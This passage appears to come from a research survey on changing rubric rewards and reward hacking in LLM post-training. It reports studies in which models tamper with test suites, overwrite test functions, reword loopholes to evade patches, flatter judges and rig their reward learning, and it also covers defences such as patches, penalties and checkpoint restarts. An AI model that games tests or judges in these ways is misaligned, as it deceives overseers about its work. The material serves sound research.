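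Reweighting can't help if the rubric has no criterion for what now separates the answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that overoptimisation comes mainly from a reward's failure to distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. The model being trained can also find a trick that the rubric doesn't cover. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of answers that describe their own advice as the most relevant, which often leads the judge to rate it that way.

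### Adding criteria to a fixed rubric

That self-praise came from the training of Rubicon, a 30-billion-parameter model whose developers used more than 10,000 rubrics. They studied how the policy exploited the reward, then wrote "defence" rubrics to penalise those tricks in later stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Bessi, 2025) reports a gain of 5.2 percentage points on humanities-focused benchmarks from only 5,000 training samples. That gain is for the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show how much the defence rubrics contributed.

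Rezaei and colleagues automate the search for missing criteria and repeat it at every training step. The current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a control policy, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric misses, and turns these into weighted criteria. This adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones, and the judge applies the combined list to every answer before the policy updates.

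A short proof supports the idea. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric lacks. The error in the policy's update is then at most

√( E‖∇ log π‖² ) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where the first factor measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a criterion that really was missing lowers this limit. The proof does not cover the addition of a wrong one.

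The paper's example shows how easily that could happen. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say so and get full marks, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. This is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, but Rezaei and colleagues treat it as a good feature that the rubric overlooks. A criterion based on that sentence would reward an error. The instructions to o3-mini make such mistakes more likely, because they require it to base every criterion on one of the answers and not on its own knowledge.

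DR Tulu, a 2025 system for writing research reports, also has an outside model propose criteria from the current answers. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model is GPT-4.1, and that DR Tulu keeps the criteria in a pool and drops those that have become uninformative.

### Training the model that writes the criteria

Guan and colleagues have the policy itself write the criteria, instead of an outside model. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers and then four sets of new criteria based on them. A frozen copy of the starting policy rejects criteria that are wrong, unsupported or redundant, and gpt-oss-120b, also frozen, scores the answers on the rest. The policy gets a higher reward for a set if more of its criteria are valid, if they distinguish between the answers, and if the resulting scores agree with those from the other three sets.

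The criteria from the set with the highest agreement go into a pool of at most ten for that prompt, where they stay for the policy's next attempt. A criterion leaves the pool once every answer satisfies it. The base rubric of two to eight criteria never changes. It contributes a score between −1 and 1 to each answer's reward, and the newer criteria contribute another in the same range.

The method by Ding's team has almost the same name, EvoRubrics, but updates the criteria differently. It attaches two small sets of extra parameters to one model, one for answering and one for writing rubrics. At each step the model writes four answers and four rubrics, and the judge scores every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average over the four rubrics. A rubric's reward has four equal parts:

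- how widely it spreads the scores
- how varied its criteria are
- how closely it resembles a rubric written by physicians
- how much the answers improve, by the physicians' rubric, when the policy revises them with the new rubric in view

Both sets of parameters then update, so the rubric writer changes at every step.

Training several parts at once can make learning unstable, because each part has to adapt to others that are still changing. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, where they trained a rubric writer together with a judge. They held one fixed while training the other, starting with the judge because, in their analysis, early updates to the rubric writer are noisier. They finished training both before policy training started, so neither changed while the policy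 trained.

### Changing how criteria turn into a reward

New criteria may have little effect if the scoring procedure dilutes them. Li and colleagues used several procedures to score answers that cited fabricated authorities. The answers averaged 0.96 out of 1 with a checklist, 0.71 with continuous scoring, and 0.42 with a procedure that subtracts points for each flaw.

EvoRS treats the criteria, the scoring procedure and the formula that combines the scores as one program that can change during training. Every five steps, GPT-5.4 reads recent answers and their scores, looks for a fault in the reward, and proposes several revisions. EvoRS then scores the same answers with the current program and with each revision. It adopts the revision that best corrects the faulty scores without disturbing the sound ones or removing useful differences between answers to the same prompt, and keeps the current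 program if no revision does better.

### RACE, step by step

The methods above revise their criteria on a schedule or whenever a prompt comes up. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes RACE, a method in which the timing depends on saturation. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both answers prompts and writes rubrics, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is the judge. Training alternates between two phases within one run.

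In the policy phase, each step works as follows:

1. The model writes a rubric and eight answers for each of 64 prompts. The judge reads the whole rubric and gives each answer a single score.
2. RACE checks whether the eight scores differ enough. At first, they fail the check if their standard deviation is at most 0.03 or if at least 70% of the pairs tie.
3. If the scores fail and the answers are themselves nearly identical in wording and meaning, RACE discards them, since no rubric could separate them. If the answers differ, it blames the rubric. It keeps them out of the policy update and stores the best and the worst of the eight for later.
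4. The policy updates with GRPO on the remaining prompts.
5. RACE counts the prompts whose answers all score high and close together. When a moving average of their share reaches 40%, the rubric phase begins.

In the rubric phase, the model writes eight rubrics for each stored prompt, and the judge scores the stored pair of answers under each one. Let m be the new rubric's score for the better answer minus its score for the worse one, and let m_old be the same difference under the old rubric. The new rubric earns

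reward = m / max( |m_old|, 0.05 )

with limits at −1 and 1. If the old scores were 0.90 and 0.80, a rubric that gives 0.85 and 0.80 earns 0.5, and one that gives 0.70 and 0.75 earns −0.5. GRPO trains the rubric writer on these rewards. The phase ends when the average reward over the last five steps is no more than 0.005 above that of the five before. RACE also adjusts its thresholds during the run, aiming to filter out about 20% of prompts and to keep the phases near 25 and 12 steps.

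Some of these rules have odd effects. If seven answers score 0.9 and one scores 0.5, 75% of the pairs tie and the prompt fails the initial check, although GRPO would have given the low-scoring answer a large negative advantage (−2.65). The rubric reward also treats the old rubric's ranking of the stored pair as correct, even though RACE stored the pair because that rubric had failed. The reward is capped at 1, so if the old rubric's scores for the pair differed by at least 0.05, a new rubric earns the maximum just by matching that difference.

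That limit may help explain why RACE contained saturation without reducing it much. In a comparison run that switched phases every 50 steps, the share of prompts on which all eight answers tied was 27–32% for most of training and reached 44% at step 1,000. With RACE, it stayed near 25% until its run ended at step 700. But the rubric writer was still producing criteria that the policy mostly met. Throughout the RACE run, all eight answers scored at least 0.8 on about three-quarters of prompts, and the average spread of scores shrank slightly.

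### Gains over fixed rubrics

Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8% over fixed human-written rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers to the team's own test prompts, and some of the public benchmarks they used have known answers.

| Source | Test | Fixed rubric | Changing reward | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, 8B | five medical, writing and science benchmarks | 52.9 | 56.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
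| Guan and colleagues, 14B | the same | 59.0 | 61.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Ding and colleagues, 4B | HealthBench Hard | 27.8 | 36.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2, also the training judge |
| Ding and colleagues, 8B | HealthBench Hard | 38.3 | 42.3 | DeepSeek-V3.2, also the training judge |
| Li and colleagues, 4B | writing | 56.5 | 57.0 | three models from different companies |
| Li and colleagues, 4B | role-play | 60.0 | 65.7 | three models from different companies |
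| Chen and colleagues, 8B | eight reasoning, coding and knowledge benchmarks | 71.0 | 73.0 | known answers and code tests |

RACE has the most objective scoring, but its benchmarks test maths, code and factual knowledge instead of the open-ended writing that rubrics are meant for. More than half of its lead over the fixed rubrics comes from a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. When the policy trained on every prompt, including those that RACE normally filters out, the average fell from 73.0 to 70.8, a drop about as large as the whole lead. The published tests do not include a run that combines the filter with a fixed rubric.

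New criteria alone also contributed little in other experiments. When Guan and colleagues had an untrained model of the same size propose criteria during the run, the average was 53.2, compared with 52.9 for fixed rubrics. Li and colleagues tested a version of EvoRS that could rewrite criteria but not the scoring procedure. It reached 61.2 on role-play, compared with 60.0 for fixed rubrics and 65.7 for the full method. Ding and colleagues found that even an untrained rubric writer led to better policies than the physicians' fixed rubrics, so some of their gain may come from scoring each answer under several new rubrics, not from criteria that adapt to the policy.

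Another EvoRS experiment provides the best evidence that timing matters. Li and colleagues took the final reward program from one run and used it unchanged throughout a new one. The new policy scored 60.6 on role-play, 5.1 points below the policy trained while the program was changing. On writing, the difference was only 0.7 points. If the gain had come only from a better final reward, the new policy should have done at least as well. It probably didn't because the final program targeted the faults of a policy that had already learned from earlier versions.

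Each of these results comes from the team that designed the method. When other teams rebuilt the earlier methods for comparison, the advantage over fixed rubrics usually disappeared. For example, *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested DR Tulu's approach on questions that require several searches. The approach gave fewer exactly correct answers than fixed rubrics in all six combinations of three datasets and two models.

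| Method | Rebuilt by | Test | Fixed rubric | Changing criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei's pairwise comparison | Ding and colleagues | HealthBench Hard, 4B | 27.8 | 8.0 |
| Rezaei's pairwise comparison | Ding and colleagues | HealthBench Hard, 8B | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| DR Tulu's pool | Li and colleagues | role-play | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| DR Tulu's pool | Tian and colleagues | HotpotQA, 4B | 38.0 | 32.2 |
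| DR Tulu's pool, with GPT-4.1 | Guan and colleagues | HealthBench | 38.9 | 42.3 |
| DR Tulu's pool, with GPT-4.1 | Guan and colleagues | LLMEval-Med | 53.0 | 52.9 |

These tests are not fair to the original systems. DR Tulu also trains its model to search and cite sources, and it was built for long reports rather than short factual answers. A team also has more reason to tune its own method than a rival's. The score of 8.0 is well below the untrained model's 22.5 and comes from a single run, so something probably went wrong in training. Still, the results suggest that changing the criteria can do harm, and that its benefit depends heavily on the details of each method.

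### Comparing scores from different versions

After a revision, the same number no longer stands for the same quality. Suppose a developer makes the criteria stricter halfway through a run and saves some answers from before and after:

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Early answers | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Late answers | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The reward in the training log rises to 0.90 and then drops to 0.60 because the new criteria are stricter. The late answers are better under either rubric, although the drop could be mistaken for a collapse of the policy. Easier criteria would raise the reward even if the answers did not improve.

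GRPO can work despite such shifts, but people and automatic rules that rely on the level of the reward are more easily misled. RACE's trigger is one such rule because it depends on high average scores. Frequent revisions could also hide the sudden late rise in reward that accompanied the deceptive refusals in the Meta and Yale experiment.

Scoring the same answers under both versions of the reward, as EvoRS does before each revision, separates a change in the reward from a change in the policy. However, it does not show which new answers the policy will learn to write under the revised reward, so a revision can look better on old answers and still create a new loophole.

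Fixed criteria provide a steadier reference. *AMARIS* (2026) divides its rubric into anchor criteria that never change and adaptive ones that do. It also warns the model that revises the rubric that drastic changes can destabilise a policy that is learning well. It limits the total reward to 5 points, which keeps the scale from growing, but a score of 4 can still mean different things under different criteria. Yazdani's model does not provide a common scale either, because it defines quality separately for each rubric.

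Rezaei and colleagues track progress on test prompts whose human-written criteria stay the same throughout training. This makes the scores comparable over time, but they cannot show improvements or exploits that the original criteria don't cover. They also cannot show the kind of overall decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Newer criteria can also outweigh fixed ones during training. Under Guan's reward, an answer that is 0.2 better by the base rubric but 0.3 worse by the newer criteria gets the lower total.

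### Wrong criteria

A model rewarded for writing rubrics that separate answers can earn that reward with criteria that penalize what a good answer should include. Ding and colleagues print a rubric that their model wrote during training for a request to list the warning signs of a dangerous throat swelling. It deducts 7 points for naming specific signs such as stridor, a harsh breathing sound, and 6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. The same rubric awards 9 points for explaining the importance of immediate medical evaluation, which conflicts with the deduction for emergency care instructions, although both criteria would separate answers equally well.

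To see how common bad criteria become, Guan and colleagues had three annotators check the pools for 20 medical prompts after each pass through the training data.

| Invalid criteria in the pool | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the frozen verifier | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Without it | 12.1% | 24.2% | 33.1% | 39.1% |

The verifier prevented most of the damage, but the share of invalid criteria still rose, and the verifier's verdicts matched the annotators' only 78.5% of the time. The share of the pool made up of valid, distinct criteria that went beyond the base rubric also fell, from 89% at the end of the first pass to 75% at the end of the fourth. Agreement among the policy's own sets of criteria can't replace a verifier, because sets from one model can share the same mistake.

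Testing on a single benchmark may not show how much the verifier matters. Without it, almost four in ten criteria in the pool were invalid, yet the policy still scored 43.1 on HealthBench, only 2 points below the full method and above the 38.9 achieved with fixed rubrics. On LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, the same policy scored 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3.

### Frozen judges and outside tests

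Freezing the judge keeps its marking standards the same when the rubric changes, so differences in the scores of the same answers come mainly from the rubric. But it also gives the policy the whole run to find the judge's weaknesses, and new criteria do not help if the judge is lenient about all of them. In the Meta and Yale experiment, policies learned to exploit a reasoning judge the same size as RACE's, and to fool gpt-oss-120b, the judge Guan's team uses.

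A judge can safely change with the policy if something outside both keeps it accurate. Tian and colleagues train a model that writes criteria and scores each step of a search, and they keep updating it while the policy trains. The step scores must add up to 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. In all six combinations of dataset and model, their method gave more exactly correct answers than the other methods tested. It works only where the correct answers are known.

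Open-ended answers are usually tested instead with a judge that took no part in training. Guan used such a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gives stronger evidence than Ding's use of one judge for both training and testing. Ding's fixed-rubric policy also trained against that judge, which makes the comparison between Ding's two policies fairer, but one could have learned to exploit the judge more than the other.

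Guan and colleagues also asked people to compare answers to 50 medical prompts without telling them which policy wrote each answer. Their policy won on overall quality for 42% of prompts and lost for 28% against a policy whose criteria came from an untrained model of the same size. That is a difference of seven prompts, which could easily be chance. Their policy was clearly more concise and relevant, but factual correctness was almost even, with 40% wins and 38% losses. The annotators did not compare it with a policy trained on fixed rubrics, so the evidence for a gain over fixed rubrics comes from a model's judgments.

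## Correcting a flawed reward in the middle of a run

A new rubric or a patched judge changes what training rewards from that point on, but the policy keeps the parameters it learned under the old reward. For essays or medical advice, researchers can't easily tell whether a correction also undoes what the policy learned from the flawed reward, because they can't count exactly how many answers still exploit the judge. Most experiments on this question therefore use programming or arithmetic, where researchers can hide the true answer from the policy and count every wrong answer that earns reward.

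### Why these experiments need a true answer

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) requires that the reward in such a task have a loophole and that true success be exact and easy to compute. Ordinary maths training has almost no loophole, while in realistic agent tasks true success is hard to establish and often a matter of judgement.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record alone can't show whether an accepted answer is correct. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Correctness then affects training only through the checker's scores, so the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. No monitor that relies on this record alone can be sure of detecting hacking, and no automatic correction based on it can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers. The agent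 that found planted biases in training logs could also use its own idea of what a good answer looks like.

Some of the findings may not carry over to judged rewards. A developer who distrusts a judge has no true reward to switch to and can only use a better judge, which may share some of the same errors. Programming exploits are also easier to define than padding and flattery, which are matters of degree, because a program either tampers with its tests or doesn't. A software patch can close a loophole completely, but in the Meta and Yale experiment, even an exact description of the trick did not stop the judge from rewarding it.

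### Three exploits and an unannounced switch

The most detailed test comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model with GRPO on about 3,200 competition problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses:

- Equality: a program can return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected output succeeds.
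- Early exit: a program can end itself with a signal for success before any test fails.
- Configuration: a program can add a file that the testing tool loads automatically and that changes how it reports results.

The model received only the problem statements. A complete test suite, kept out of training, gave the true score. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed suite and below 0.1 on the complete one.

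With the flawed reward, the pass rate on the flawed suite rose to 0.86. The true pass rate peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Hacks reached 25% of answers at step 164 and eventually levelled off near 65%.

The team also tested whether the model could explain the exploits before it used them. At each checkpoint they showed it the same set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and whether there was a specific way it could pass while failing the task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each reply from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of known hacks for which the model got at least 4 on all three questions. Scores began to rise sharply around step 27 for the first question, step 47 for the second and step 103 for the third, all well before hacking became common.

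At step 180, when 40% of answers were hacks and the probe score was 0.74, the team copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. The team did not tell the model about these changes.

In each of three copies, the team fixed two of the three weaknesses. Sixty steps later, hacks of the remaining type made up 49–61% of answers, depending on the type, so each copy was hacking more than before the patch. The model's ability to explain the remaining exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did. This earlier rise could serve as a warning, but only for exploits the developer already has examples of.

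In another copy, the team switched to the true reward. Hacks fell from 40% to 6% of answers within 20 steps and then to 3%, while fully correct programs recovered towards 49%. The probe score barely moved. After 80 steps, the team brought the flawed reward back, and hacks reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

### How much the true reward undid

Beigi and colleagues conclude that the true reward stopped the model from using the exploits but did not remove its ability to reason about them. They call this ability PRIME, after the paper's title, and see it as a precursor to reward hacking.

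The comparison between 22 and 164 steps overstates how unusual the rebound was, because the 164 steps include the time the model took to discover the exploits. The paper offers a fairer comparison with checkpoints from before hacking took hold. Those with under 5% hacks but a high probe score averaged 37% hacks 20 steps later. After 80 steps of the true reward, the model was in much the same position, and its hacking rebounded no faster than theirs. The correction seems to have returned the model only to the point just before hacking took off.

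The 3% of answers that were still hacks could explain the rebound, whatever the model understands. For example, if the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, there is a 39% chance that at least one is a hack. Training can reinforce the exploit as soon as the flawed reward returns, without the policy having to rediscover it. On-policy training also has trouble removing the last few hacks, because it can discourage only what the policy writes. A longer period on the true reward might have slowed the rebound, but the team tried only one length.

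The probe is an imperfect measure. The scoring instructions for the first question reward a clear, well-argued assessment and bar judges from using test results, so a confident mistake can score well. The ability to explain why a bad program passes its tests is also useful for reviewing code, and training on the true reward does not push a model to lose it. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had the highest probe score of the models compared, 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size.

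Another copy received random rewards, and its probe score fell to about 0.15, the level of an honest model. The paper infers that the ability survives under any consistent reward and fades only without one. But training on noise might also make a model worse at explaining code in general, so the inference needs evidence that this copy kept its other skills.

The best evidence that the ability contributes to hacking comes from an experiment on the model's activations. The team found directions in the activations that corresponded to high scores on the three questions, and removed those directions while the model worked. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while ordinary coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. The model also wrote fewer partly correct programs and had more ordinary failures, so the intervention affected more than hacking.

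### Why suppressed hacking can return by itself

A model can stop hacking and start again even if nobody changes the reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often replaced the tests with new ones that their own programs failed. They went back to trying to solve the problems until about step 25, but seldom succeeded. Then they overwrote the tests again, this time with code that only printed a message and could not fail.

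With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama 3.2 3B solved fewer and did return to it. The team also limited how many correct answers could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking came back in both models. A correction is therefore more likely to last if the policy can earn enough reward honestly, so hard tasks need closer watching after a patch.

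### Patches that the policy can read

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, patched loopholes repeatedly within a run and showed the patches to the model. Each of their 72 simulated environments is a set of rules, such as airline ticket conditions or drug patent law. For 32 of them, the team took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote strategies for doing well under the rules. Gemini 3 Flash translated each strategy into actions, worked out the effects and calculated a score. After each round, the system wrote a patch for every successful loophole and added it to the prompt, and any strategy that broke a patch received no reward.

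This is closer to a judged reward than the programming experiments are, because a model interprets both the strategies and the patches. Over 10 rounds, the policy rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real amendments had closed.

The team then extended training to 100 rounds in five environments.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Strategies passing in the last round |
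|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Later strategies often used the same loophole as earlier ones, but with wording that seemed to comply with the patches. Liu, Mou and colleagues attribute this to patches that addressed how an exploit looked rather than how it worked.

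The last column suggests another reason. If passing means complying with the patches, then in four environments every strategy in the last round earned zero reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from. A patch list that rejects everything can therefore remove the reward for the exploit without training the policy to do anything else.

The study also tested general defences in three environments. With no defence, the policy found 70% of the known loopholes. It found 67% when its trainable parameters were reset every three steps, and 67–73% under KL penalties of various strengths. In a separate test on all 32 historical environments, making the penalties for bad outcomes up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but changed the final share little. Those penalties applied to results such as a suspended account, so a strategy that avoided such results could still exploit the rules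 without being penalised. These figures count loopholes found at any time in the run, so they measure how well a defence prevents discovery, not how well a patch works afterwards.

The choice of which loophole to patch first can matter more than the number of wrong answers the patch blocks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares two patches applied to the same checkpoint. On each prompt, the checker accepted two wrong strings, one shared by all prompts and one specific to that prompt. One patch blocked the shared string and the other blocked all the prompt-specific ones, so both removed the same number of accepted errors. After further training, true accuracy was 98.7% with the first patch and 90.9% with the second. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38. Rewarding a shared string on one prompt can make it more likely on others, so leaving it unpatched does more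 damage. The checker's reward stayed at 0.973 or above in every case, so the difference in accuracy could not be seen from the reward.

### Penalties and clean data

A developer can detect the use of a loophole and reduce the reward, instead of closing the loophole. Khalifa and colleagues compared this with cleaning the training data. In their task, the policy must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test. An answer is a hack if the test passes but the expression doesn't solve the original problem.

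The team first fine-tuned models on 15,599 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were hacks. During later reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned this way came to hack in over 96% of its answers. Without the fine-tuning, the same model did not learn to hack. The team then repeated the training with several defences, each in place from the start of reinforcement learning or earlier. The experiment therefore compares separate runs and doesn't test a correction made after hacking is established.

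With the penalty, a correct answer earned 1, a hack 1 − p and a failed answer 0, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All the defences kept hacking below 20%, but their effects on honest performance differed. A strict instruction not to tamper with the tests reduced the share of truly solved problems to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. With penalties, this share recovered and kept rising. Removing every hack from the fine-tuning data worked best, with almost no hacking and about 78% of problems solved.

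The penalty's effect depends on how many answers in the group are correct. The table gives the advantage of a single hack in a group of eight under standard GRPO.

| Other seven answers | Hack's advantage without a penalty | Hack's advantage with p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| all fail | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| one correct, six fail | 1.73 | 0.28 |
| four correct, three fail | 0.77 | −0.59 |

If every other answer to a problem fails, the penalty makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. On problems the policy can't yet solve, a hack that earns 0.25 is therefore reinforced as strongly as one that earns 1. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that hacking returns when honest success is rare. Scoring a hack at or below a failure would remove this reinforcement.

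Cleaning the data works less well when some bad examples remain. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 63.5 out of 100 on a measure of hacking after it was fine-tuned on 605 examples of reward hacking mixed with ordinary ones. The base model scored 20.9. Deleting 151 of the hacking examples made no difference, but replacing them with honest answers to the same prompts lowered the score by 21 points. This matters for judged rewards because no filter is likely to catch every bad example.

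Baldo and colleagues tested adding penalties during a run with a judged reward. Every five steps, a large language model examines 32 recent answers and their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every answer, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 points from its score. Their counselling model's final score on the outside benchmark was 3.80 with the penalties and 3.37 without them. In creative writing, the scores were 60.5 and 54.8. Without penalties, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

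Correcting the reward during training clearly helped here. The most common habits became much rarer but never quite disappeared. The system drops a penalty when none of the sampled answers trigger it. This saves effort but is risky because the reward model still favours the habit, and the rebound in the programming experiment shows how quickly a rare behaviour can spread once it is rewarded again.

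### Learning a correction from comparisons

Written patches and penalties need someone, or some model, to describe the fault. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learn the correction from preferences instead. Their method keeps the original reward and adds a second term:

repaired reward = original reward + g

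The correction g is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, the method optimises a policy for the current reward, collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and refits g on all the preferences so far. The reward therefore changes between rounds of optimisation.

The loss has three parts. The first is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which makes the repaired reward agree with the preferences. The second keeps the correction g near zero wherever the original reward already ranked a pair correctly. The third applies to pairs it ranked wrongly and keeps g near zero for the preferred behaviour, so the correction mainly changes the reward for the rejected behaviour. Suppose the original reward gives 10 to bad behaviour and 6 to good behaviour. Raising the good behaviour to 12 would fix the order, but the bad behaviour would still beat anything else that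 scores under 10. Lowering the bad behaviour to 4 fixes the order and removes that incentive. The second and third parts count for less in later rounds, in case the original reward has other kinds of faults.

The method comes with a guarantee: if the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it performs at least as well as the reference policy by the true reward. Roughly, if the comparisons had favoured the reference policy, the repaired reward would have changed and the policy with it. The proof assumes that

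- the preferences contain no errors and reflect how far each behaviour falls short of the best possible one
- someone compares every behaviour of one policy with every behaviour of the other
- the repaired reward agrees with all these preferences
- each round finds the best policy for the current reward.

Real training would break all of these. The guarantee is also only as strong as the reference policy, and it doesn't ensure that the policy will ever stop changing.

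In tests, the method still did well under looser conditions. The team used four simulated tasks (pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid world) and simulated preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. The repaired policies beat the reference policy in all four tasks, and after the first round no rival method did better in any of them. New policies trained from scratch on the repaired reward also did well, which is good evidence that the reward itself had improved. But overoptimisation was still possible, because performance in the insulin task eventually fell when the team optimised the repaired reward for longer.

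Baldo's penalties are a similar correction for language models, since they also leave the original reward in place and mostly lower the scores of overrated answers. They are easier to inspect than a neural network, but they depend on a model detecting the fault. A learned correction can fix faults nobody has described, if the people comparing answers can tell which is better.

### When to patch, penalise or restart

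A patch is the best response when a developer understands how the loophole works, can close it completely and finds it before the policy uses it often. Moya and colleagues show that part of the pressure towards hacking grows with the share of rewarded answers that are already hacks, so an early patch faces less of that pressure. If several loopholes are known, it makes sense to close them all together where possible, and otherwise to start with those that work across many prompts. In the programming experiment, fixing two of three loopholes only moved the hacking to the third.

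If the loophole can't be closed but its use can be detected, a penalty is more suitable. With the penalty, a hack should score no higher than an honest failure, and the penalty should stay in place after hacking becomes rare. Detection doesn't have to cover every answer. In a small test by Moya and colleagues, a model had to replace digits according to rules, but the checker covered only the last two digits. After ordinary training, 99.4% of answers were accepted but only 2.2% were correct. When the team fully checked a random quarter of the accepted answers during training and penalised the wrong ones, 95.2% of answers ended up correct. For judged rewards, careful human review of a sample could serve the same purpose, although reviewers make mistakes that an exact check does not.

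Once hacking is widespread, going back to an earlier checkpoint is probably better than correcting the current policy. In the programming experiment, the true pass rate peaked around step 100, as the model began to explain the exploits and long before it used them often. Restarting there with a repaired reward would have discarded 80 steps that mostly made the model worse. Beigi and colleagues did not try this, but it fits the results of Wolf and colleagues, whose policies recovered best when each round restarted from the base model.

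Restarting from an earlier checkpoint helps only if the developer also fixes the reward, since the policy can otherwise find the same exploits again. The checkpoint must also predate any training on data that taught the habit. Training on the o4-mini solutions had made models more likely to hack before reinforcement learning began, and the goblin habit in OpenAI's models may have persisted after its reward ended because earlier answers were reused as training data.

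With a judged reward, the hardest part is choosing which checkpoint to return to, because there is no true pass rate to show when quality peaked. A developer can save checkpoints often and have people compare answers from several of them, without seeing the training scores, before deciding how far back to go.

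## When the policy can influence what it will be rewarded for

Developers usually correct a reward using people's or models' judgments of what the policy has already written. The policy's answers therefore affect what it will be rewarded for next. A policy that plans ahead could choose answers that steer the judgments towards a reward that is easier to earn.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent can influence what it will be rewarded for. Their agent learns its reward from people while already optimising it, so the target changes within a single run. The agent also knows how its actions will affect what it learns.

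### Choosing whom to ask

Suppose an agent must ask one of two raters what its goal should be, and will adopt the answer. It knows that rater A will endorse goal X, which would earn it 10 points, and that rater B will endorse goal Y, which would earn it 4. If the agent maximises the reward it ends up with, it will ask A, whether or not people want X.

In symbols, let h be a complete history, meaning everything the agent does and observes. A learning process ρ gives each candidate reward R a probability after each history, P(R | h, ρ). The value of a policy π is then

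value = Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

The history h appears both in the score, R(h), and in the probability that R is the reward that counts. The agent can therefore raise the value either by doing well under a given reward or by producing a history that makes an easier reward more likely to apply.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that limit the second option. Here, e(h) is the probability-weighted average of the candidate rewards after history h.

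- A process is unriggable if Σ_h P(h | π) · e(h) is the same for every policy, from any point in the history onwards. The agent may learn which reward applies, but it can't shift the average in advance. A process without this property is riggable.
- A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on the environment, μ, so the agent can discover it but not choose it. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

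The same two raters can produce all three kinds of process, depending on what the agent expects them to say.

| What the raters would say | Expected goal if it asks A | Expected goal if it asks B | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says X and B says Y, for certain | X | Y | riggable |
| each says X or Y with equal chance, independently | half X, half Y | half X, half Y | unriggable but influenceable |
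| both give the same answer, X or Y with equal chance | half X, half Y | half X, half Y | uninfluenceable |

In the second row, the agent can't predict which rater will give the answer it prefers. But if the raters disagree, its choice of rater still determines the goal, so the goal isn't an existing fact for the agent to discover.

Unriggable processes can still lead to very bad behavior. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the coin lands, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

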